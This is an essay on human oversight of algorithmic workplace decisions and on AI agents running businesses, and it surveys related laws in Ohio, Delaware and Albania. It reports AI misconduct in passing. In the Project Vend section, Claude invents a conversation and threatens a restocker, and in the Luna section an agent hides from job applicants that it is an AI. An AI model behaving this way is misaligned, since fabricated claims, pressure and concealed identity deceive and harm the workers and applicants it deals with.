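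SB 947 may be easier to defend than state laws on how companies develop AI models, because it regulates how employers treat their staff, which states have long done. It also exempts systems that employers need to comply with federal rules or contracts on defence, space, national security or the development of aircraft. Its definition covers both simple statistical scores and neural networks. If Congress overrode only state rules on AI, the law might still apply to the scores but not to neural networks, which would give employers a reason to switch to neural networks even though they are harder to explain.

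## Experiments on whether human reviewers really decide

California's rule on corroboration, the EU's rule on platform accounts and Article 22 of the GDPR all depend on a person who can spot a wrong recommendation and is willing to reject it. Researchers have tested how well people do this in hiring, lending, document checks and court decisions. None of the experiments below tested decisions to discipline or dismiss a worker. The hiring experiments come closest, because their reviewers also judge a person from a file and a score.

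### Automation bias, quasi-automation and the moral crumple zone

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias leads people to overlook problems a system fails to flag and to act on its incorrect advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

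Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, coined the term "quasi-automation" for a process that is automated except for a human who rubber-stamps the result. One of Wagner's examples is border control, where an EU guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation: the person has little time, few qualifications, little support or incomplete information, has to adapt to the system, carries heavy liability if it fails, or hardly ever disagrees with it. The Amsterdam appeal court took a similar view of Uber's reviewers.

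Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest to an automated system often absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank. The operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that the plant needed, and early news coverage blamed the accident on human error. A manager who signs a dismissal based on a vendor's faulty score could be blamed in the same way.

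### Job applicants and biased advice

In a survey cited by the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organizations with AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested what such a review achieves when the software is racially biased.

The researchers recruited 528 people in the United States through an online platform. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates. Four candidates were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had matched their résumés so that neither group was better qualified. The fifth candidate was unqualified, so anyone paying attention had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

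Participants did this four times, first without advice and then with recommendations from a simulated AI. For jobs paying $110,000 to $135,000 a year, the results were:

| AI advice | How often the advice favoured white candidates | Chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
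| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. Those who rated the software's advice as poor were only partly protected from its bias. They were still about 45% less likely to favour white candidates for these jobs when it was severely biased towards the other candidates.

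The experiment may exaggerate how far people defer at work. Because the candidates were equally good, the advice only broke a tie, and participants lost nothing by following it. A manager who finds an approved leave form in a worker's file has a reason to reject the score, but these participants had no such reason to reject the advice. Managers also face ties, though, for example when they choose which of several similar employees to lay off. Each choice can look reasonable, and the bias appears only when someone counts the results of many choices, which makes it hard to notice for a reviewer who sees one file at a time.

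### Professionals who rejected better advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found much less deference in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to make 12 choices, each between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

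A third of the professionals received no advice. Another third had "generic" software, which took account of gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The rest had "fair" software that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic software that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed both kinds equally often, so the warning made no measurable difference. They also followed neither kind closely. Even when the software rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

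This cost them money. The team's longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), shows that the borrowers bankers chose with the generic software repaid 110 points on a loan of 100, while the borrowers the software recommended repaid 120. Bankers without software got 109, about what they would have got by choosing at random, so the reviewers added no visible skill of their own. The ten-point gap probably overstates the software's advantage, because the researchers tested it on the same applicants they had trained it on.

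Participants often disagreed with the software, but this did not remove the bias. Without software, they slightly favoured women. With the fair software that preference disappeared, and with the generic software it turned into a preference for men. Italian applicants also did worse under the generic software. Software can shift decisions in this way even when reviewers often override it. For example, reviewers comparing a man with a woman 1,000 times might choose the woman 510 times without software. If software recommended the man every time and they followed it in 55% of cases, they would override it 450 times but still choose 60 fewer women than they would have alone.

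Gaudeul and colleagues call the behaviour they saw algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. There is some evidence of it outside the laboratory. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) cites 2018 research in which hiring managers often overruled algorithmic recommendations because of personal biases rather than relevant knowledge about the candidate.

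The two hiring experiments differ in too many ways to show why one group deferred and the other didn't. The European participants were professionals with money at stake. They had also stated their preferences about applicants beforehand, which may have made them more likely to stick to them.

### Managers and judges

In a newer experiment, described in the preliminary paper *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,261 human resources and finance managers to check and approve five job descriptions or budgets each. The documents contained deliberate mistakes. The researchers varied only whether they attributed the documents to an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee.

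Across all managers, the label had no statistically significant effect. But among the 23% whose organizations already listed AI agents on their organizational charts, managers who believed an AI employee had written the documents caught 7 percentage points fewer errors than those who believed an AI tool had, a relative drop of about 16%. This implies they caught roughly 37% of the errors instead of 44%. They also requested further review more often, and assigned more of the responsibility to the AI system and less to themselves. This subgroup had only about 290 managers, divided among three labels, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

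If the result holds up, it makes Elish's concept more worrying. Managers who think the system is responsible may check its work less carefully, and the employer or the public may still blame them afterwards.

Judges seem harder to influence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that the first randomized field trial of a risk score found no effect in a sample of 1,891. The review also cites evidence that such recommendations lose influence over time. These findings suggest that people don't always end up obeying software. But a judge who ignores a score isn't necessarily catching its mistakes, and judges may find it easier to disagree with software than a warehouse manager whose superiors check how many warnings she issues.

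Managers' predictions are a poor guide to whether they will override AI. In a ResumeTemplates.com survey of managers who use AI, reported by HR Dive, 58% used it when deciding whom to fire. 91% said they would override a layoff recommendation they disagreed with, but 43% let AI make layoff decisions unsupervised at least occasionally. Gaudeul and colleagues found no relation between how much participants said they relied on the software and how often they followed it. A manager may also sincerely intend to override bad advice but never disagree with the advice they get.

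### How many wrongful sanctions get through

Suppose a system flags *N* people for a sanction, a share *f* of the flags are wrong, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of the wrong ones. The number of people wrongly sanctioned is:

*N* × *f* × (1 − *d*)

If 10% of 1,000 flags are wrong and the reviewer catches 30% of the errors, the employer wrongly sanctions 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 70 people. The number would be 63 if the reviewer caught 37% of errors, and 56 if the reviewer caught 44%, as the managers in Wiles's subgroup did with the AI tool.

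Better software can help as much as better review. Halving the share of wrong flags to 5% would cut the 70 wrongful sanctions to 35, as would raising the share of errors that reviewers catch from 30% to 65%. But reviewers who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them. If the share they caught fell to 10% as the software improved, 45 people would still be wrongly sanctioned.

Employers and regulators can't usually observe *f* or *d*. What they can count is overrides, and three very different situations produce the same number of those:

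| Wrong flags per 1,000 | Share the reviewer catches | Overrides | People wrongly sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 30 | 0 |
| 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| 500 | 6% | 30 | 470 |

An override rate of 3% could therefore mean an accurate system with an excellent reviewer, or a terrible system with a reviewer who approves almost everything without checking. This weakens Wagner's seventh sign, which treats rare disagreement as strong evidence that the reviewer lacks real authority. A low override rate is a good reason to investigate, but a law that set a minimum rate would be a mistake. If only 1% of flags were wrong and the law required reviewers to override 5%, they would have to overturn at least 40 correct flags in every 1,000.

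Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people don't reliably prevent the harm algorithms do, so requiring oversight falsely reassures agencies. He said this leads them to adopt flawed systems and lets them escape accountability for the results. Later experiments mostly support his claim about people's abilities. But by the same arithmetic, a reviewer who catches 30% of errors still spares 30 of the 100 people the software would have wronged. Review does more harm than good only if the reassurance leads to much more automation. If an employer with a reviewer felt safe enough to apply the same system more widely, and it flagged 1,500 people instead of 1,000, the employer would wrongly sanction 105 people, compared with 100 under the original use without review.

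### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An employer can measure *d* directly by adding cases it knows to be wrong to the reviewer's queue. It might copy an old file, leave the approved sick note in it and mark the worker for unexplained absence. The reviewer must not be able to tell the copy from a real case, and the employer must remove the copy before anyone receives a warning.

Suppose the employer plants 50 such errors over a year and the reviewer catches 15, or 30%. If she also overrides 30 of 1,000 real flags, those flags probably included about 30 / 0.3 = 100 errors, of which she missed about 70. With a sample of only 50, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%, so the number of people wrongly sanctioned could be anywhere from about 40 to 130. Even the low end of that range rules out the reassuring explanation of her 3% override rate.

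The test must include sound cases as well as wrong ones. A reviewer who rejected 45% of flags at random would catch 45 of 100 errors, more than the reviewer in the example, but would also cancel 405 of 900 justified sanctions. Researchers therefore have to measure accuracy as well as agreement, as *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) does in an experiment on parole decisions.

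An employer that designs its own test has a reason to make the errors obvious. A regulator could avoid this by supplying the test cases or by basing them on mistakes that workers had proved on appeal. Planted errors also can't reveal the kind of bias found in the Washington experiment, where no single choice was wrong. Detecting that bias requires comparing outcomes across groups.

Walter (2023) recommends relying on human overseers only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand, and The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues for compulsory tests. Wiles and colleagues have shown that researchers can measure managers' performance in an experiment by planting errors, but this is not evidence that routine testing would improve decisions in a real workplace.

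### What helps a reviewer disagree

Reviewers need the power to refuse, because noticing an error doesn't help if they can't stop the sanction. But that power isn't enough. Every participant in the two hiring experiments was free to reject the software's advice, and biased software still changed whom they chose.

Protecting reviewers from punishment may also help, but there is less direct evidence for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes the design principle that overriding the system should not harm a reviewer's career. The EU's platform directive already protects some overseers from this. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the European professionals, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. This suggests that some reviewers would accept a doubtful score even when nobody threatens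 them, so protection might need to come with an explicit instruction to disagree.

None of the experiments above compared reviewers who had different amounts of time per case. The nearest evidence is a randomized experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An employer creates the same problem if a manager can confirm a warning with one click but has to write a paragraph to cancel it. The employer could fix this by requiring a paragraph for either decision.

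The case for giving reviewers independent evidence rests mainly on logic. A reviewer who sees only a broken scanner's log, as California's law allows, can't catch the scanner's errors even with unlimited time. The European experiment gives some indirect support, since its participants were given the same facts about the applicants as the software and had little to add. By contrast, The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare experts in the UK who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice, though one example can't show that extra information made the difference.

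Explanations and practice appear to help less. The Parliament Magazine also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. In the Washington study, participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about a job's status, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

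A more promising method is to make reviewers think before they see the AI's answer. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) mentions "cognitive forcing functions", which are interface features that prompt people to think more carefully about an AI's recommendation. In one version, reviewers make a decision before they see the output. In the Washington experiment, people who chose without advice treated the two groups equally. But they never saw advice about the same candidates afterwards, so the result doesn't show whether people would keep their first judgement after seeing a contrary score.

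Employers could try this, but a manager would have to read every file properly. The manager would record a provisional decision, see the score and then record a final decision. For the manager who fired 97 of 100 people, this would show how much his decisions depended on the scores, as would the earlier test with unscored files.

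## AI agents as managers, and laws that bar AI from office

Laws on human review assume that software gives a score or recommendation to a manager, who acts on it. A language-model agent can do the manager's job itself. It is an AI model connected to tools such as e-mail, a phone line and a payment account, and it pursues a goal over many steps without human approval for each one. Since 2025 Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, has put such agents in charge of several small businesses, two of which have human staff.

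### From an office shop to a staffed café

In the first trial, Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let the AI model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. It had no staff of its own, but it could pay Andon Labs by the hour to restock the shelves. At one point it referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find someone else to do the restocking.

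In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop run by an AI agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000 and a three-year lease and was told to make a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire, according to an Andon Labs post quoted by the trade news site blooloop. It also set the prices and opening hours. It made faulty staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes some of the resulting surplus.

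The same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an AI agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model. Baristas make and serve the coffee, while Mona handles almost everything else, including hiring (PBS, *The barista is human*, 2026). *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the first week. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff warned that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. By May the café had made just over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, according to The Durango Herald.

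### What the agents could make people do

When a rota is faulty, an employee loses an evening or a day's pay, whereas the company bears the loss from a bad stock order. Luna and Mona assign work and schedule shifts. They also choose whom to hire, a power that Uber's dispatch software and Amazon's idle-time tracker operated without.

The agents' authority over staff looks weak, however. The Stockholm baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called it the "Hall of Shame". Workers who can publicly mock an instruction can probably also ignore it, so it is closer to advice than to an order.

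Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs describes the businesses as having zero human "decision-makers". But Fortune (2026) reports that Luna's two full-time workers are employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. If Luna cheated them, they could sue a company run by people. Because their pay is guaranteed, the store is also a poor test of how an agent would treat staff whose pay it could cut. Andon Labs runs these trials partly to find out how agents fail, so it has good reason to watch for mistakes and publish them. An employer that used an agent to avoid paying a manager would have less reason to do either.

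Luna also did not tell some applicants that it was an AI when disclosure seemed likely to put them off, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the company's post. People who would rather not work for software can't avoid it unless they know an AI is hiring. A duty to disclose would solve this with fewer drawbacks than a ban.

### Ohio's House Bill 469

Some state legislators want to bar AI from management posts. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, nobody could appoint an AI system as an officer, director or manager of a corporation, partnership or other legal entity, and no AI system could serve in such a post or a "similar role". Any such appointment would be void. The bill sets no fine for violations. It also declares AI systems nonsentient and would not allow them to marry, own property or be held liable.

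Representative Thaddeus Claggett, who introduced the bill, wants to keep humans in control of machines, according to Fox News. A House committee held three hearings on it, the last on 13 November 2025, but the Ohio Senate's *House Bill 469 Committee Activity* lists no vote. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the two-year session ends this month.

Legislators in 12 states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). None of the four laws settles whether an AI system may run a company, because a corporation is already a legal person and the software in charge of it does not need to be one. The bills that mention corporate office come from Ohio, Wisconsin and Missouri. Wisconsin's did not become law. The Missouri House of Representatives'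 *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* lists almost the same posts as Ohio's bill.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that such laws close the question of AI personhood permanently. That is too strong, because a legislature can repeal its own laws. The objection also has little to do with the clause on corporate office, since a state could let courts recognize a conscious AI one day and still require companies to have human directors.

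### An agent behind a human's title

The website of Andon Labs' store, Andon Market, has carried a motto signed "Luna, Owner". If the company opened a copy of the store in Ohio with HB 469 in force, it would have to drop the title "Owner", but it would not need to change anything in the shop.

Whether Luna could be "store manager" depends on what the bill means by "manager". The word follows "officer" and "director", so a court might take it to mean the manager of a limited liability company, a formal post in company law, rather than the person who runs a shop floor. On that reading, the ban would leave out nearly all jobs that involve giving orders at work.

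Under the broader reading, Andon Labs could name one of its founders as store manager and leave Luna to hire staff and write the rota. An employee could argue that Luna still "serves as" manager, since the bill lists serving separately from being appointed. This is a good argument, but it may fail because the bill voids only a "purported appointment", which would not exist if nobody appointed Luna.

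A void appointment may not help a worker much either. If Luna dismissed her by e-mail, she could argue that Luna had no power to do so, but the founder could then simply confirm the dismissal. Italy's decree on platform work is stronger on this point because it voids the automated deactivation itself.

Two other clauses of HB 469 would probably help her more. One makes the owner or user of an AI system responsible for direct or indirect harm it causes, and the other requires owners to keep proper oversight of systems that could affect people's welfare. Both apply whatever the company calls the agent. California's SB 947, which covers decisions to discipline or dismiss, also applies regardless of what the agent is called.

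Legislators could extend the ban to any system that hires, directs or dismisses people. The ban would then govern who makes decisions, which raises the familiar problem of proving that a human made them. The narrower ban on AI holding office still has some use, because directors and officers have legal duties and can face personal penalties. If only software held those posts, nobody would bear those duties or penalties.

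### Delaware's plan for companies run by AI

Delaware is considering the opposite rule. The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC) and define its "manager" as an AI agent. An AIC would have a single owner, either a person or another business. If the agent stops working, the owner runs the company until a new agent takes over, and must designate one within 30 days. A court may dissolve an AIC that has had no AI agent for 30 days, so a human who ran it for that long could put the company at risk.

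Draft legislation in Delaware would let AI run companies for a trial period of 30 months, overseen by a committee that admits each one. No legislator had introduced the draft as of 19 November 2026, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

At Andon Market the legal employer is an ordinary company. An AIC could probably employ staff itself. "Anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company," its main drafter told Spotlight Delaware. The draft pays little attention to what this would mean for workers:

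- An AIC must tell its counterparties that it is a temporary test, but the draft defines a counterparty as an "entity", a term that excludes individuals. Read literally, this gives a supplier the warning but not a shop assistant.
- Participants can ask for exemptions from state laws. Criminal and consumer-protection laws always apply, while employment law is not on that list. An agency can refuse to waive the rules it enforces.
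- Records that participants give the state are exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, so a journalist could not request a file of complaints from staff.

One clause in the draft would help workers by creating a presumption that an AI agent intended whatever it did or told another person to do, along with the foreseeable consequences. An employer could not easily escape a retaliation claim by saying that software has no intentions.

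Most of the criticism concerns liability. On 26 October James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports the letter and quotes Andrew Baker, a law professor, as saying that the owners' protection from liability seems excessively generous.

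The draft is less clear than either side suggests about whether owners must cover an AIC's debts. Suppose the state sets the minimum capital at $50,000, and an AIC with $90,000 in assets owes its staff $200,000 for unpaid overtime. Under one section, the owner does not have to pay the company's debts merely because they own it. Another section requires the owner to add money until assets exceed debts plus the minimum, here a little over $160,000, and lets creditors enforce this. A court would have to decide whether the owner owes nothing or most of the bill.

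Even a firm capital requirement may not be enough. The economic paper summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business into many thinly funded ones. If a chain of ten shops became ten companies, an underpaid worker could claim only against the one that employed her. Delaware's committee could prevent this during the trial by refusing applications, but that would be harder if AICs later became as easy to register as other companies. Zucca adds that many of these entities may run on the same model, so one defect could harm people at all of them.

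Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, defend the plan by arguing that a prohibition is unlikely to succeed, because AI-run businesses without a legal home in the United States will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. This is plausible for an agent that trades or writes code online, but a café with a lease and three baristas can't move offshore, and its staff are the people a ban on AI authority would protect. Both writers also have an interest in the plan. Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the plan's development with the state, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, whose office would collect the formation fees.

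### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant from the government's online services portal, as the minister in charge of public procurement. Rama said Diella would make tenders free of corruption. However, the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human is still accountable for its decisions.

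This is the reverse of the Ohio problem, because the software has the title and a human has the legal power. A law like HB 469 would force Rama to drop the title, but officials could still use the software to score bids. A company that loses a contract would gain more from a right to see how the system scored its bid and to have a named official reconsider it.

### A manager who can be held to account

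A training slide attributed to IBM and dated 1979 states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. A human manager who dismisses someone unfairly may have to explain it to a tribunal and may lose money or a career, whereas an AI agent has no money or career to lose.

The usual reply is that the employer stays liable, as Andon Labs does for Luna. This answer is nearly complete for a worker who wants back pay, because she would sue the company even if a human had dismissed her. It is weaker where the law limits what the owner owes, as Delaware law may, or where the worker can't prove what happened. A human signature can also shift blame onto a junior manager who had no real say, as in Elish's "moral crumple zone".

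Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems could own property and make contracts, so that the law could hold the systems themselves accountable, according to AI Frontiers. A court might, for example, cut off a lawbreaking agent's access to computing power. AI Frontiers concedes that nobody yet knows whether such penalties would change an agent's behaviour. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) calls legal personhood for AI unjustified and disastrous, and recommends control by natural persons, registration, and decisions that people can read. A simpler proposal in Kentucky would bar anyone from using AI as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

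### Understanding and contesting a decision

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that public decisions lose legitimacy when they depend on systems too opaque for people to understand or take part in. Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that those who use such systems to govern others owe the community an explanation that lets it judge whether they are using their power legitimately. Both arguments can apply even when the software is perfectly accurate, whereas on Raz's account that accuracy would count in the software's favour.

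Both writers are mainly concerned with power over a public, which differs from power in a workplace. Mathias Risse, writing in Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues' *Current and Future Approaches to AI Governance* (2022), says that democracy gives people some ownership of common affairs and leads many of them to recognize each other as responsible agents. Few employees have that kind of ownership at work, whoever their boss is. But they depend on their jobs for income, and many can't easily leave, so they still have good grounds to demand reasons.

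Human managers often fail the same test. They have favourites, forget promises and dismiss people for reasons they would not admit. A language-model agent can at least give a reason at any hour, in the worker's own language. But its fluency is a risk, because it can make a reason convincing even when that reason did not produce the decision.

These arguments support rights to an explanation and an appeal more clearly than they support a ban. A worker who can appeal an agent's decision to someone with the power to reverse it has more recourse than one whose human boss has the final word. Anyone who supports a total ban has to believe that people are owed a human decision-maker even when they receive an explanation and a person hears every appeal. Some people do believe this, because they think a dismissal should come from someone who knows what it is to lose a job. Their argument is hard to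 refute, but it applies much more to dismissals than to shift schedules.

### Do people obey a software boss?

Workers seem to distinguish between these decisions. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee asked people to judge managerial decisions made by either an algorithm or a human. They found the two equally fair and trustworthy for assigning and scheduling work, but they trusted the algorithm less and thought it less fair for hiring and evaluation. The participants read about imaginary decisions, so the study can't show how they would feel after a year under such a system. Still, it counts against a ban that treats all these decisions alike.

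People may obey a boss they consider unfair, so obedience is a separate matter. In a small laboratory study from 2013, *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier and colleagues gave participants the tedious job of renaming files and urged them to continue when they wanted to stop. When a human gave the orders, 86% continued to the end, compared with 46% when a small robot gave them.

Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) found a similar difference in four experiments with 1,701 people, reported in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*. This suggests that staff may be more willing to refuse an order they think is wrong if it comes from an AI manager, a benefit that critics of AI managers rarely mention.

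It would be unwise to rely on this at work, because participants in an experiment can refuse and go home, while a driver who refuses Uber's software loses income. The Stockholm baristas, who had a secure employer, laughed at Mona's orders, while Amazon's warehouse workers put off going to the toilet. Penalties probably explain this difference more than people's opinions of software do.

### The dispute among AI companies

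In November 2026, AI companies were divided over whether AI should have authority over people. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge.

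Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

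Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but management does not fit neatly on either side of it. Writing a rota is a task, like planning a delivery route, but it also determines when twelve people must work. An agent can acquire authority over staff through a series of such tasks without anyone deciding to give it a post.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

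In a workplace, the human with that control would normally be the employer. A model that followed the code perfectly would stop when a café owner told it to, but it could still send the baristas a rota they had no power to refuse.
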